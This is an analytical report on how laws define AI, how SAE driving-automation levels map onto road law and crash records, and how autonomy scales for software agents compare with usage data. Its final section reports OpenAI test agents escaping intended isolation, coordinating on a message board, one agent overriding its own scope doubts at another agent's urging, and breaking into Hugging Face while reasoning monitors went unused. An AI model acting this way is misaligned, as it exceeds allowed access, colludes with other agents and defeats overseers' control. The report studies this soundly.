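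Poretschkin tested how much the dispute matters by building two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 borrower records. Both used logistic regression. For the first, an algorithm chose the cut-off points for variables such as income, and another automated procedure chose which variables to keep. For the second, people made both choices, and the computer only fitted the weights.

Poretschkin ranks systems by how much the data shapes them:

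- **Level 0:** people fix everything in advance.
- **Level 1:** data sets the numbers in a fixed formula.
- **Level 2:** data selects among alternatives that people have listed.
- **Level 3:** data builds the structure itself, such as the branches of a decision tree.
- **Level 4:** the system also learns its own way of representing the data, as large language models do.

The first scorecard is at level 3 and the second at level 1. Level 3 clearly counts as inference in Poretschkin's view, but levels 1 and 2 are uncertain. If the guidelines exclude regression, the first scorecard is AI and the second probably is not.

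The two scorecards nevertheless treat applicants similarly. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, each ranks the defaulter as riskier about 85% of the time. Both give 8 points to someone with no recent payments between 30 and 59 days late. Someone with two or more such payments gets −28 points on the first scorecard and −29 on the second. Since 20 points double the odds of repayment, having two or more late payments rather than none divides the odds by 2^(36/20), or about 3.5, on the first scorecard and by 2^(37/20), or about 3.6, on the second.

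A bank might therefore escape the Act by having its staff choose the cut-off points, while still making nearly the same decisions. Poretschkin found that replacing all the automated choices with human ones would lower a scorecard's level, but small corrections, such as merging two similar income bands, would not. This is a poor incentive, because replacing the choices hardly changes the applicant's risk of an unfair refusal.

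Villalobos-Quesada (2026), in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, applied the Act's definition to SPIDeRR, a logistic regression tool that estimates the probability of rheumatic disease from a questionnaire. Researchers chose the questions, a computer fitted the weights, and the weights will stay fixed in use. Villalobos-Quesada divided the definition into seven elements but could not determine whether the tool met it, because it was unclear whether the tool had enough autonomy or capacity to infer.

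That conclusion is more cautious than the guidelines require. The Commission counts programs that depend on manual input as autonomous and learning during development as inference. The remaining doubt comes from the exclusions. Villalobos-Quesada suggests that paragraph 42 probably covers methods for computing regressions faster, not the regressions themselves, but notes that the Commission set no threshold for its performance test.

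A court could settle the question, but Poretschkin's paper of June 2026 and Villalobos-Quesada's of September both treat the boundary as open, and neither discusses a judgment on Article 3(1).

### Trials with companies and public bodies

The uncertainty in company trials has mostly been about the level of risk. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) describes how appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in business, classified 106 company systems under the draft Act:

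| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

If all the unclear systems were high-risk, the high-risk share would rise from 18% to 58%, far above the Commission's forecast of at most 15%. The results varied by department. In human resources, 9 of 10 systems were high-risk, while 13 of 14 in marketing were low-risk and 7 of 10 in accounting and finance were unclear.

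The doubts were about how people would use a system. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether an app that predicts when a lift needs repair is a "safety component", or whether suggesting a route to a lorry driver counts as allocating a "task". Some cases were unclear only because the descriptions were too short. The study provides little evidence about Article 3(1), because all 106 systems came from a library of AI applications.

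In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave 78 employees of a large multinational company an online tool for classifying AI systems under the final Act. The tool reduced Article 3(1) to three tests: whether the system generates outputs from input data, makes decisions with some autonomy, and infers responses rather than only following fixed rules.

Eleven employees used the tool while researchers watched. They often struggled to tell whether the definition covered their system, even in this simplified form. The other 67 used it alone, and 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned a question about other EU product laws. The participants assessed different systems, so the trial cannot show how often two people would agree about the same one. Schnitzer and colleagues also collected their data before the Commission published its guidelines,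 which might have helped the participants.

Organisations may also have reasons to prefer one classification over another. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 Dutch government organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The auditors concluded that these organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. By contrast, Villalobos-Quesada describes researchers who treat simple statistical tools as AI to be safe, and a Dutch non-governmental organisation that recommends doing so. An organisation could do both, by calling a tool AI and then rating it low-risk.

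The Dutch government also offers a guide for deciding whether a technology is an AI system, according to NL Digital Government. Such a guide can make officials' decisions more consistent, but it cannot determine whether logistic regression counts as an AI system across the EU.

### Scoring the definitions themselves

Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, tested the wording of definitions instead of asking people to apply them. Their method, VADER, checks a definition against seven requirements. For example, the definition should use unambiguous and objective terms, cover every AI technique, and leave out ordinary software and work from other fields such as engineering. None of the seven definitions they scored passed.

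Bezerra and colleagues gave both OECD definitions, from 2019 and 2023, their worst rating, "critical risk". They argued that a thermostat could meet both definitions because it is a machine that makes decisions affecting a physical environment. They gave the same rating to Biden's 2023 executive order, which uses the definition of AI that Congress enacted in 2020, so most of their criticism also applies to that statute. For the EU, they rated the Commission's 2021 proposal, which differs greatly from the final Act.

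The thermostat is a stronger objection to the 2019 definition than to the 2023 one, which requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs. A simple thermostat would fall outside the AI Act's definition because people wrote its only rule.

The choice of requirements also determines much of the result. Bezerra and colleagues ask for definitions based on rational behaviour, so section 238(g) would score lower for comparing machines with people, regardless of which systems it covered. They recommend a list of techniques found only in AI, but the EU abandoned its own list during the negotiations. None of the seven requirements concerns harm, so a definition could meet them all and still exclude a hand-written rule that wrongly denies families their benefits.

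### Five systems under three definitions

The differences between the laws are easier to see when all three are applied to the same software. The table assumes the following systems:

- A benefits office uses a spreadsheet in which staff have written the income limits and formulas by hand.
- A bank uses a logistic regression score whose variables and cut-off points its staff chose.
- An email company uses a spam filter trained on labelled messages.
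- A chatbot uses a large language model to answer questions.
- A coding agent uses a similar model to plan changes to a program, edit the files and run tests with little supervision.

The words in quotation marks are those that decide each case.

| System | Section 238(g), 2018 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), 2020 | Article 3(1) of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spreadsheet | Arguably yes: "cognitive task" | Probably no: "automated manner" | No: "infers" |
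| Credit score | Probably yes: "machine learning" | Probably yes: "automated manner" | Probably yes, but disputed: "infers" |
| Spam filter | Yes: "learn from experience" | Yes: "predictions" | Yes: "infers" |
| Chatbot | Yes: "neural networks" | Probably yes: "predictions" | Yes: "content" |
| Coding agent | Yes: "intelligent software agent" | Probably yes: "human-defined objectives" | Yes: "infers" |

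The definitions differ most clearly on the benefits spreadsheet. Like other programs with hand-written rules, it arguably meets the definition in section 238(g) but probably not the one in the 2020 statute, and the Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets. If the office replaced its income limit with one that software had fitted to past decisions, the answer under both newer definitions could change, even if the amount stayed the same.

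The chatbot's status is uncertain only under the 2020 statute, which mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content. Bezerra and colleagues argued that the OECD's 2019 definition missed generative AI for the same reason. A lawyer could reply that a chatbot's text counts as predictions because a language model writes by predicting one word or part of a word after another. The Commission accepts that content can be a sequence of predictions in a technical sense, but the AI Act lists content separately, so the question doesn't arise there.

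Walker doubts whether agents that set their own goals have "human-defined objectives", and this doubt applies to the coding agent. An agent told to fix a bug may decide for itself to rewrite a related file, but it probably still qualifies.

The spam filter is AI under all three definitions, but this has little effect in the EU, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Benefits decisions and credit scoring are on the Act's list of high-risk uses. For the spreadsheet and the credit score, the meaning of "infers" can therefore determine whether anyone has to manage the system's risks, document its accuracy and arrange human oversight.

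## Levels of driving automation in law and in accident records

The EU AI Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy" but does not define any levels. Road law often does, and regulators in the United States and elsewhere have adopted or adapted the six levels of driving automation in SAE J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International. Accident records are better for cars than for most AI products, so cars offer a good test of whether levels of automation correspond to levels of danger.

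### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021 edition) assigns a level to each feature rather than to the whole car. One car may have cruise control at Level 1, a motorway assistant at Level 2 and automated valet parking at Level 4. Its level at any moment depends on which feature is running.

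| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over on failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
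| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead is Level 1. If the car also steers to stay in its lane, the combination is Level 2. The driver still has to watch the road, because a Level 2 feature cannot recognise everything that might happen there.

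At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person in the driver's seat only has to be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 feature needs no such backup. If it fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle, it brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder and turning on the hazard lights.

In an interview SAE International published in 2021, the committee's chair, Barbara Wendling, said the committee wanted "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5. She rejected the marketing term "Level 2-plus" for that reason. The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 is finer. If a double-parked van blocks a driverless taxi and someone in a control room steers the taxi around it with a joystick, the taxi is Level 3. If that person instead sends instructions and the taxi steers itself, it is Level 4.

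### What the levels are meant to do

SAE International lists several purposes for J3016, including clarifying the driver's role and answering "questions of scope" for laws and regulations. But it describes the levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". J3016 can therefore help a legislature specify which vehicles a law covers, but not what the law should require of them.

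The document also describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. For example, driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades on fixed courses behind barriers, but a Level 3 feature that handles bad weather and mixed traffic on open roads is much harder to build. The levels are ordered in another sense, because at each step the system takes over more of the driver's work or can do it in more places.

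A car's level also does not measure its safety. Automatic emergency braking does not raise the level because it acts only for a moment. A new car that brakes by itself for a cyclist and a fifty-year-old car with no electronics are both at Level 0 while their drivers do the rest of the driving.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to how it intends the feature to work. SAE International considers it impossible to specify a complete set of tests that would verify a level. A Level 3 feature stays at Level 3 even if the person who should take over has fallen asleep. Classifying features by intention makes sense for a shared vocabulary, but if a law attaches duties to a level, the manufacturer's duties depend on its own stated intention.

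### How the levels entered road law

Technology and Society traces the levels to Germany, where an expert group at the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) published a scale in 2013 that ran from "driver only" to "full automation". SAE's task force largely adopted it in January 2014 and added a sixth level for cars that can drive anywhere. SAE's J3016 credits BASt, which confirms the borrowing.

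The US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published its own five levels in May 2013. Its top level covered roughly what SAE divides into Levels 4 and 5. In September 2016 the agency switched to SAE's definitions in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. NHTSA's public chart *Levels of Automation* now reduces these definitions to short phrases, such as "system drives, you ride" for the top two levels.

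California made the levels part of the law in its rules on testing automated vehicles. The 2018 version cites J3016 and covers vehicles capable of Levels 3, 4 or 5. Tesla told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that its feature for driving on city streets was Level 2, so the company did not have to file the reports that other companies filed on their automated test cars.

The SAE levels are less visible in European legal texts. UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, covers systems that drive on motorways and prompt the driver to take over when necessary. These are Level 3 systems, though the regulation does not call them that. Most of the regulation consists of performance requirements. For example, the system normally has to wait at least ten seconds after prompting the driver before it starts to stop the car.

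A German law of 2017 lets drivers turn their attention away from the road while a "highly or fully automated" function is running, provided they stay ready to take over. Those are BASt's names for its top two levels, not SAE's names for Levels 3 and 4. The law resembles J3016 because both drew on BASt's levels. In 2021 Germany added rules for driverless vehicles in approved areas, which require a human "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely.

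Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use numbered levels. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if one of its features can make it travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. This definition resembles SAE's bright line. J3016 has no counterpart to the safety requirement, which the Act ties to the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The think tank interface points out that the Act also shifts liability from the person in the car to manufacturers or software developers.

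### The same scale for ships and for AI in general

The scale has also spread beyond roads. CCNR, the commission for navigation on the Rhine, defines its highest level of automation as "sustained and unconditional performance" of all navigation tasks. J3016 uses the same phrase for Level 5, so the commission almost certainly adapted SAE International's text. The commission calls this level "autonomous", a word SAE avoids because even the most advanced systems obey their users' commands. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites J3016 as a precedent for autonomy scales for software agents.

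For AI in general, the most likely successor to the levels of driving automation is the 2022 ISO/IEC terminology standard. It states that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of automation". This is the OECD's 2019 sentence with "autonomy" changed to "automation", which fits ISO/IEC's strict definition of autonomy.

The table in clause 5.13 of that standard runs from no automation through assistance and partial, conditional, high and full automation, with autonomy as the highest level. The first six names match J3016's and appear in the same order, so ISO/IEC very probably took them from the driving levels or from a text based on them. But the definitions differ. In J3016, high automation works only under certain conditions, while full automation does not have that limit. In the ISO/IEC table, a highly automated system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention,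 and a fully automated one performs all of it. A driverless taxi that serves only Phoenix is therefore "high" in J3016 but arguably "full" under ISO/IEC.

A later draft, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2023), uses the table to introduce the more practical question of how an outside person can observe a system, intervene and take control. It advises designers to plan transfers of control carefully because there may be uncertainty on both sides during a transfer. The table alone does not show whether a transfer would succeed in time.

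### Why raw crash counts mislead

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems (J3016's term for Levels 3 to 5). IIHS (2026), a safety institute funded by US insurers, calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with these systems.

Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, presented an analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which a Level 4 or 5 system was running within 30 seconds before the crash. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, sorted a set of the same size by what the vehicle was doing before the crash and what kind of crash followed. Espeland cautions in the slides, with good reason, that "no safety claims are being made".

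For most of this period, companies had to report an automated driving crash if it caused any property damage, but a Level 2 crash only if it was serious. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists triggers such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated air bag. A scrape with a parked car therefore entered the records if a driverless taxi caused it, but not if a Level 2 car did. Companies also can't report crashes they never hear about, and a driverless taxi operator learns of far more minor crashes than a carmaker whose customers own the cars.

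According to NHTSA, companies sometimes reported the wrong level, listing Level 2 systems as automated driving systems or vice versa. NHTSA also says its online charts, one version of which runs to 15 May 2026, may count a crash more than once because several companies can report it with different details.

The data collected under the order do not include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo, an operator of driverless taxis, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. Dividing the 1,493 crashes by that distance would not give a meaningful rate, because the crashes include other companies' vehicles and the two numbers cover different periods.

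Roads matter as well. Suppose drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, and a Level 2 feature makes no difference on either. If people do 90% of their driving with the feature on motorways, but only 30% of their driving without it, the rates are:

- **With the feature:** 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million miles
- **Without it:** 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 crashes per million miles

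The feature appears to prevent 58% of crashes although it prevents none.

### Driverless taxis compared with human drivers

The best available comparisons address these problems by matching human drivers to the places where the taxis operate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies of Waymo by Kusano and colleagues, both published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

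The first study covered 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo's taxis had about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 80% fewer than the 2.8 for human drivers. They had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, 55% fewer than the 4.7 for human drivers. The second study covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

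Insurance claims offer a separate check because they do not depend on NHTSA's reporting rules. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability* reports that Di Lillo and colleagues examined claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

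The injury result is based on only two claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. If crashes occur independently, a count of two is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an underlying average between 0.24 and 7.2, which is 72% to 99% below the human figure. This interval is slightly too narrow because it treats the human figure as exact, but even its lower end is a large reduction.

Deaths are harder to compare, and even a record of none in 170.7 million miles would not prove that the taxis are less likely than the average driver to kill someone. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average driving would involve about two deaths over that distance. A fleet as safe as the average driver would have about a 13% chance of having none. The chance would be higher on city streets, which have fewer deaths per mile than the national average.

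Waymo employs some of the researchers behind these studies, but outsiders can check much of the underlying crash data. A more important limit is that the results cover only one company's cars in a few cities. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared Uber drivers, supervised automated cars, driverless Waymos and driverless Cruise taxis within San Francisco. They were right to treat the two driverless fleets separately, even though both were Level 4.

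In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. SAE lists pulling over after a problem as an example of reaching a minimal risk condition. The ability to reach such a condition separates Level 4 from Level 3. The manoeuvre caused further injury because the software had assessed the collision incorrectly. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month.

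### When a person is supposed to intervene

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 showed a different weakness in supervised systems. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The law paper *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) cites the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report on the crash.

That report found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, when the car was some 115 metres away and travelling at 43 miles per hour. The software did not determine that it needed to brake hard until 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to intervene. The system could not alert that person.

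The operator steered less than a second before the impact and braked only after it. In its 2019 final report, the board concluded that the operator had been looking at a phone and, if watching the road, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

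Uber was developing a driverless taxi, so under J3016 the system counted as Level 4 even during tests. SAE International specifically says that supervision by a test driver does not make such a system Level 2. But the operator had the same job as a Level 2 driver, which was to supervise the system. A count of deaths by level would put this one under high automation, although the safeguard that failed was the human operator.

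More recent cases follow the same pattern. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes of Avride's automated cars in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles or failed to stop for slow ones. In August 2026 Avride recalled 223 vehicles to correct how they changed lanes and merged.

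*NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports a federal investigation of openpilot, Level 2 software that owners can add to their cars. The five crashes, all into stopped vehicles, killed three people and injured 11. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identifies three further fatal crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly running, although the public records are partly redacted. These cases show that drivers relying on Level 2 systems can die or kill others, but not how often this happens. A report that a feature was running also does not establish that it caused the crash.

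How well a car keeps its driver attentive may matter more than its level. In the interview with SAE International, Wendling said that drivers could defeat Tesla's early steering-wheel sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. General Motors' Super Cruise, which was Level 2 like Tesla's system, used a camera to watch the driver's face and switched off if the driver did not pay enough attention. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) makes the related criticism that J3016 clarifies who is primarily responsible for controlling the vehicle, but not how the person and the system should interact from moment to moment.

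### Levels as a way of assigning responsibility

Supporters of J3016 can reply that the levels were never meant to measure risk. The text supports them, because J3016 disclaims any judgement of performance and warns against calling a feature unsafe merely because it falls short of a given level. On this view, the difference between Waymo's and Cruise's records is not an objection to Level 4, just as differences in skill among surgeons are not an objection to the word "surgeon".

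The reply works for J3016 but only partly for the laws that use it. A police officer who finds a driver asleep, or a court hearing a lawsuit, needs to know who must watch the road. But J3016 assigns technical roles and leaves legal responsibility to legislatures. California instead used the levels to decide which vehicles need a testing permit. That treats Level 3 and above as a proxy for needing oversight, which covers too few vehicles if a Level 2 feature that drives through cities poses similar dangers.

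The crash evidence does not support a general rule that more automation makes vehicles either more or less dangerous. Waymo's taxis are among the most automated vehicles on public roads, and they injure people less often than human drivers in the same areas. But nobody has published comparable rates for all the levels, and Cruise's taxis had the same level of automation as Waymo's.

Regulators can still use the levels when a rule depends on the driver's role. In June 2026 the US Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in cars with higher levels of automation, as Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives, and regulators can identify such cars by their level. They need a braking test to determine whether the car stops in time for a pedestrian.

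## Autonomy levels for software agents, compared with records of use and incidents

The levels of driving automation describe how a person and a car share a single task, whereas one software agent may do many, such as sorting email and updating a customer database. Researchers have proposed levels for agents anyway, and Singapore has adapted one set for official guidance.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. A chatbot that can delete a file, rather than only explain how to, is an agent under this definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used stricter criteria to select products for study. An agent had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls by itself, change something in its environment and adapt to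 new tasks.

### What the scales measure

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user's involvement. It names its five levels after the user's role. It illustrates every level with the same request, for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, and keeps the model and tools the same. The last column of the table gives the closest level in Singapore's guidance.

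| Level | User's role | How the report gets written | Singapore's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | "Agent proposes, human operates" |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time | "Agent and human collaborate" |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can pause it and request changes | No separate level |
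| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only for things like passwords or a final go-ahead | "Agent operates, human approves" |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can only read its logs or shut it down | "Agent operates, human observes" |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

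An earlier scale from Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), ranks systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of tasks they handle, and treats autonomy as a separate choice about deployment. But the separation is incomplete because, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, its levels of autonomy correlate with its levels of generality. Feng and colleagues object that a powerful model can be useful at every level of autonomy.

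The two scales also use "consultant" for opposite roles. In *Levels of AGI*, the AI is the consultant at level 2 and helps only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at Level 3 and the agent runs the project. The term "consultant-level agent" in a contract could therefore refer to either arrangement.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed another scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). Its levels rise as users give less input and developers write less of the code, and they argue that risk rises too. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) instead treats autonomy as the ability to complete long sequences of actions in complex environments without supervision. An agent that could work alone for a day but has to ask permission every minute ranks high on this measure and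 low on Feng and colleagues' scale.

Under Feng and colleagues' scale, the developer chooses the agent's level, much as a carmaker does under J3016. They propose that an outside body then check the choice and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. Testers would find the level by running the agent alone on a set of tasks and, if it failed, giving it increasing help until it passed. An agent that passed without help would be Level 5.

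This test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An error-prone agent that never asks for help might fail when working alone and receive a low level, even if its developer designed it to run unsupervised. A supervisor would most need to catch the mistakes of an agent like this.

### What regulators have done with the levels

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. A footnote to the framework's four levels of human involvement cites Feng and colleagues' paper, so the borrowing is certain. IMDA dropped the consultant as a separate level, but its collaborative level lets a person pause the agent and request changes, which Feng and colleagues place at Level 3.

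IMDA also separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. It advises organisations to consider both, and whether the actions are reversible. Under this approach, an agent that can only read a database is less worrying than one that can delete it, even if both work alone. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

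In China, three government agencies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In Sinocism's English translation, the guidelines define an agent as a system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks autonomously. This definition treats autonomy as something every agent has and does not divide it into levels.

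In the United States, NIST began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a request for information on security, a concept paper on identity and a series of listening sessions. These are ways of collecting views and do not bind companies.

The EU AI Act is binding and generally covers agents built on large language models, but it defines no levels of autonomy. The provider's obligations depend mainly on the agent's use and the model inside it.

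Some risk schemes outside government rely on the levels more heavily. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, meant for agents that organisations build for themselves, uses autonomy as a proxy for danger. It adopts all five of Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

### One product, several levels

Staufer and colleagues applied the five levels to 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. They worked from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not run experiments on the agents' behaviour.

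Many of the products operated at more than one level. Chat assistants mostly ranged from Level 1 to Level 3, while browser agents, which click through websites for the user, reached Levels 4 and 5. On business platforms, the person setting up an agent is in charge, at Level 1 or 2, but the finished agent may start whenever an email arrives and run at Levels 3 to 5 with nobody involved. ChatGPT can answer a question at Level 1 and act on websites at Level 4 in the same chat window, and its user may not realise which request will have real consequences.

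The top of the scale fits some products badly. Feng and colleagues' Level 5 includes an emergency off-switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents. *Defining AI Agents* cites research according to which fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. People who use different scales can disagree about whether any agent has reached the highest level.

Eight of the 30 products had known incidents or reported security concerns: two of the five browser agents, three of the 12 chat assistants and three of the 13 business platforms. Browser agents, the most autonomous group, had the highest share, but one fewer case would have given them the lowest. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, so the absence of a known problem is weak evidence of safety.

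### What users do with the controls

Anthropic measured how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. By default the agent asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users turned on automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used the product about 750 times did so in more than 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for less experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. By this measure they supervised the agent more actively, even though their approvals gave it more autonomy. Anthropic attributes this to users switching from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. That is plausible, but they may also have set harder tasks that needed more correction.

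This way of working does not clearly fit any of Feng and colleagues' levels. The agent needs no approval, as at Level 5, but the user can redirect it at any time, as at the lower levels.

Requiring approval does not guarantee supervision either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. IMDA suggests monitoring how often human reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond. If a reviewer approves every payment within a second, the agent is nominally at Level 4 but in practice close to Level 5.

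The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

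Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product jointly determine autonomy. This fits the records better than the view that the developer alone decides it. The developer decides which settings exist, the user picks one and chooses how closely to watch, and the model may stop to ask the user. An official who assigns a level before release can therefore set a maximum, but cannot know how much autonomy the agent will have in use.

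Anthropic also had Claude rate almost a million agent actions for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores for similar actions.

| Activity | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Checking that a computer system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

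A scheme based only on autonomy would put the strictest controls on the last two. Anthropic chose such examples from the extremes, so they show that risk and autonomy can diverge, but not how often. The scores are also rough, because Claude saw each action with limited context and could not tell whether a trade was real or part of a test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems, although OpenAI had meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200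 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

All these agents were supposed to work without a person approving their steps, so Feng and colleagues' scale would put them at about Level 5. Their level therefore cannot explain why some attacked and most did not. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 that attacked would be 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined in.

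The agents did not end up on the board at random, so contact with other agents may be less decisive than it looks. Many agents on the board were stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and tasks from that group made up 93% of those discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to look for help. Some agents also read the board and refused to take part.

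Once there, the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and Wijk and colleagues believe they achieved things that none could have managed alone. One agent hesitated because the attack seemed to fall outside its task, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI agent, so a system could count as Level 4 because a second agent approves its actions, with no person involved. A law that used the levels to guarantee human oversight would have to specify that the user is human.

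The incident also weakens an argument for Level 5 agents. Feng and colleagues suggested that developers might be justified in building them for closed environments, where they cannot affect the outside world. OpenAI's test was supposed to be such an environment, but the agents got out. A risk assessment based only on the access OpenAI had granted would have missed the danger.

Monitoring was the other weakness. OpenAI had tools that check a model's written reasoning for misbehaviour but did not run them on this test. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and the alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June a different monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents, but staff decided they did not need to stop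 the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

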